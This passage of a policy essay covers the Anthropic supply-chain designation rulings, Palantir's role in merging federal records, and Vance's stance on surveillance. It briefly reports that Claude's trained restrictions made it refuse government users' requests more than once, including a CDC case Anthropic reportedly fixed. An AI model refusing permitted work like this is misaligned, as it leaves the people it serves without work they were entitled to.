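| Law behind the designation | A procurement law dating from 2010, for military and intelligence systems | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
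| Whose sabotage the law covers | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| Why the court thought the government acted | To punish Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Result | Struck down the designation and blocked Trump's and Hegseth's wider bans | Upheld the designation, 2–1 |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had violated Anthropic's rights to free speech and due process, and called its evidence "slim". The Pentagon had warned in a memo that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during military operations, but the company showed that it can't access or change a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models whose workings are opaque. Its remaining claim was that it couldn't trust Anthropic, and Lin thought this rested largely on the company's criticism. She also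 noted that on 4 March, a day after the formal designation, Michael had written to Amodei, "we are very close here".

In the appeals court's opinion, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (D.C. Cir. 2026), Judge Gregory Katsas held that the Pentagon had ample reason to see a risk, because Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude and these had stopped it more than once from doing what government users asked. Lin had discussed one such case, in which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version, and found that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix it. Her point about access doesn't fully answer Katsas, since training can make a model refuse a task without anyone at Anthropic intervening. But the Pentagon tests each model before using it and could look for such refusals.

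On free speech, Katsas relied on the order of events, as quoted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree to Contract Terms* (2026). Amodei published an essay in January calling for limits on military AI, but the Pentagon kept negotiating and acted only after he rejected its terms. This is good evidence that the refusal triggered the break. But Michael's memo also listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the risk had grown, so speech probably played some part.

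Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the 2018 law didn't authorize the Pentagon's action. At the hearing in May, she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach by the government", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026), Frazier criticized the panel for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words pointed to different threats. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), Morse predicted on 20 November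 that the full court would probably agree to a rehearing, because it had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. The September ruling still stood then.

Neither court had to decide whether using AI for mass surveillance of Americans is legal. Even if Anthropic wins completely, the Pentagon can buy another company's model, as Lin acknowledged. Hegseth had told Amodei that many other suppliers had never raised these concerns. Company contracts are therefore a weak protection for the public. Guariglia, who sided with Anthropic on surveillance, told the House subcommittee that Congress should set the limits.

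### Palantir and merged databases

Palantir makes software that searches and organizes large sets of data. Its customers include ICE and the Defense Department. In March 2025 Trump ordered agencies to share more of their records with each other, and his administration chose Palantir to help. *President mass surveillance*, by VanDowe and Van Bloem, published by the liberal watchdog Media Matters, gives the most detailed list of criticism of Vance over the company. Citing The New York Times and The Guardian, it says the apparent goal is a merged database including a person's student debt, wages, bank account number, biometric data and disability status.

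The push to share data and Palantir's role in it are reasonably well documented, but the existence of a single finished database on every American is not. VanDowe and Van Bloem call such a database an apparent goal and a possibility, and they cite no evidence that the government has built one.

Merging records would matter even though the government already holds them. A disability office that could see wage records might catch someone who claims benefits while working full time. An official with access to the merged records might also look up a political opponent's debts and medical history. The Privacy Act of 1974 generally requires a person's consent before one agency gives their records to another, but it has broad exceptions, including "routine uses" that agencies define for themselves.

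Thiel, a co-founder of Palantir, hired Vance, backed the venture capital firm that Vance started in 2019, and brought him to his first meeting with Trump in February 2021. He also helped pay for Vance's Senate campaign. VanDowe and Van Bloem put his donations in support of the campaign at $15 million.

### Critics on the right

Much of the criticism of these ties comes from people who might otherwise be Vance's allies. Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, said in April 2026 that Vance was "a creation of" Thiel's political efforts to build "a surveillance state". The podcaster Theo Von, who had hosted Vance the year before, warned in June that a company like Palantir would end up "owning all of this information". Joe Kent, a former Trump administration official, said it was dangerous to give the federal government a "central node", whether Palantir or another company ran it.

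The comedian Tim Dillon criticized the administration in the week after Vance told Bartlett that he feared an AI-powered social credit system. On his own podcast, Dillon asked what a merged database of health and criminal records would be for, and suggested "birthday cards". He said he shared Vance's worry about a credit score, but on Joe Rogan's show he accused the administration of "a little bit of gaslighting" about AI and mass surveillance.

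A social credit score requires linked records, and Dillon thought the administration was already having Palantir link them. That argument doesn't depend on Thiel's money. If he meant that the government is building such a score, he went too far, since nobody has shown that it is. But linking records is the first step either way, and a later government could use the merged records for a purpose that this one had ruled out.

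Other attacks are much weaker. Bannon also suggested that Vance, Thiel and Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, were "in bed with" the Chinese Communist Party, but VanDowe and Van Bloem quote nothing from him to support it. Some of the other people they list, including the white nationalist Nick Fuentes, are extremists or conspiracy theorists. Their dislike of Palantir is little evidence of what its software does.

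### The replies

Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said on the *All-In* podcast in April, "We don't collect data. We don't have any data." He compared accusing Palantir of surveillance to accusing Excel of it. He has a point about responsibility, because government agencies gather the records and decide what to search for. Critics who talk only about Palantir may not hold those agencies accountable enough.

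But analysing information is part of surveillance too, and Palantir sells tools for it. Excel is also a poor comparison, since Microsoft sells the same spreadsheet to everyone, while Palantir adapts its software to an agency's databases and work.

The administration's legal case is that it buys data lawfully and that elected leaders, through the military chain of command, should decide how to use AI. Todd Blanche of the Justice Department made the second argument against Anthropic, writing that military authority belongs to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company". That argument is persuasive about who should decide but much less useful for determining what limits they should accept. Neither Congress nor the Supreme Court has yet settled the rules for data the government buys.

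The security case is that searching more data saves lives. Joe Lonsdale, another co-founder of Palantir, said its software would have made it "very easy to stop 9/11". He can't test that claim, and he has an interest in promoting it. But agencies that held separate pieces of information about the hijackers did fail to put them together, so combining records is valuable in some investigations. That supports sharing records about suspects more than merging everyone's records.

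The conservative commentator Ben Shapiro argued that China would not give up AI, so if Americans came to see the technology as evil and abandoned it, "We'll just lose." That is a reasonable reply to people who want to abandon AI, but most of Palantir's critics object to a particular use of it. It isn't obvious how merging Americans' health and tax records would help the country compete. Dillon feared that "in the guise of fighting China, we're going to become China", and Vance himself had said in Paris that he condemned authoritarian governments' use of AI to surveil people.

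### A closer exchange with AI companies

Some groups want AI companies and the government to share more information. In *AI Seeks Government-Sanctioned Spying on Dissenters* (2026), published in the liberal magazine The American Prospect on 20 November, Boguslaw reported that AI industry groups had spent months asking the government to designate AI as critical infrastructure, a status that dams, nuclear facilities and hospitals already have. He wrote that the designation would let AI companies and federal law enforcement exchange more information about American citizens.

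One proposal he describes came in August from Americans for Responsible Innovation, Brad Carson's group. The group argued that nearly every other critical sector now relies on AI, and called for a presidential national security memorandum. It had fought the industry-backed preemption of state laws, so it doesn't simply speak for AI companies.

The proposal has an ordinary security reason: if someone threatens to attack a data centre, its owner should be able to warn the FBI quickly. Boguslaw's sources told him that the designation would serve largely to increase surveillance of AI's critics. They were predicting the effects of a policy the government had not adopted, and much would depend on the details. A rule could let companies report threats of violence but forbid them to pass on the names of peaceful protesters or what customers tell a chatbot. Without such limits, an agency might get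 for free from an AI company the kind of personal information it now buys from brokers.

### Is Vance inconsistent?

The charge of inconsistency is strongest when the government buys data. Vance worries about companies surveilling Americans, and the FBI pays for information that companies have gathered about them. These purchases also give brokers another reason to keep collecting. His assurance that the White House was "on top of it" looks weak given that Patel, testifying a month later, defended the practice and promised no new limits.

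The charge that Vance ignores government surveillance was fairer in February than it is now. In June he named governments as well as corporations, but he didn't mention any federal programme, although Patel had testified three months earlier. He also didn't make clear whether he thought the FBI should need a warrant to buy location data.

Vance could argue that government surveillance is more accountable than corporate surveillance, because voters can remove a president and judges can restrain one, while nobody elects a company's CEO. That would fit both his complaint about "some tech CEO" scoring people and the administration's case against Anthropic. The argument works poorly for data the government buys, since agencies can buy it without a judge's approval and voters can't easily object to purchases they don't know about.

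The Anthropic dispute is a less clear example of inconsistency. The Pentagon denied wanting to conduct mass surveillance, and an official could oppose such surveillance while objecting to a supplier's veto. But the administration could have written its own ban on mass surveillance into the contract, without giving Anthropic a role in enforcing it. That would have left the decision with the government and given Americans some of the protection Vance said he wanted.

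Vance's ties to Thiel are even weaker evidence. They give him a reason to treat Palantir leniently, but they don't show that he has done so, and his remarks to Bartlett were not good publicity for a company that sells data analysis to governments. A vice president also has little direct authority over the FBI or the Pentagon, but Vance could use his public platform to back the warrant bill, which already has a Republican sponsor, Mike Lee.
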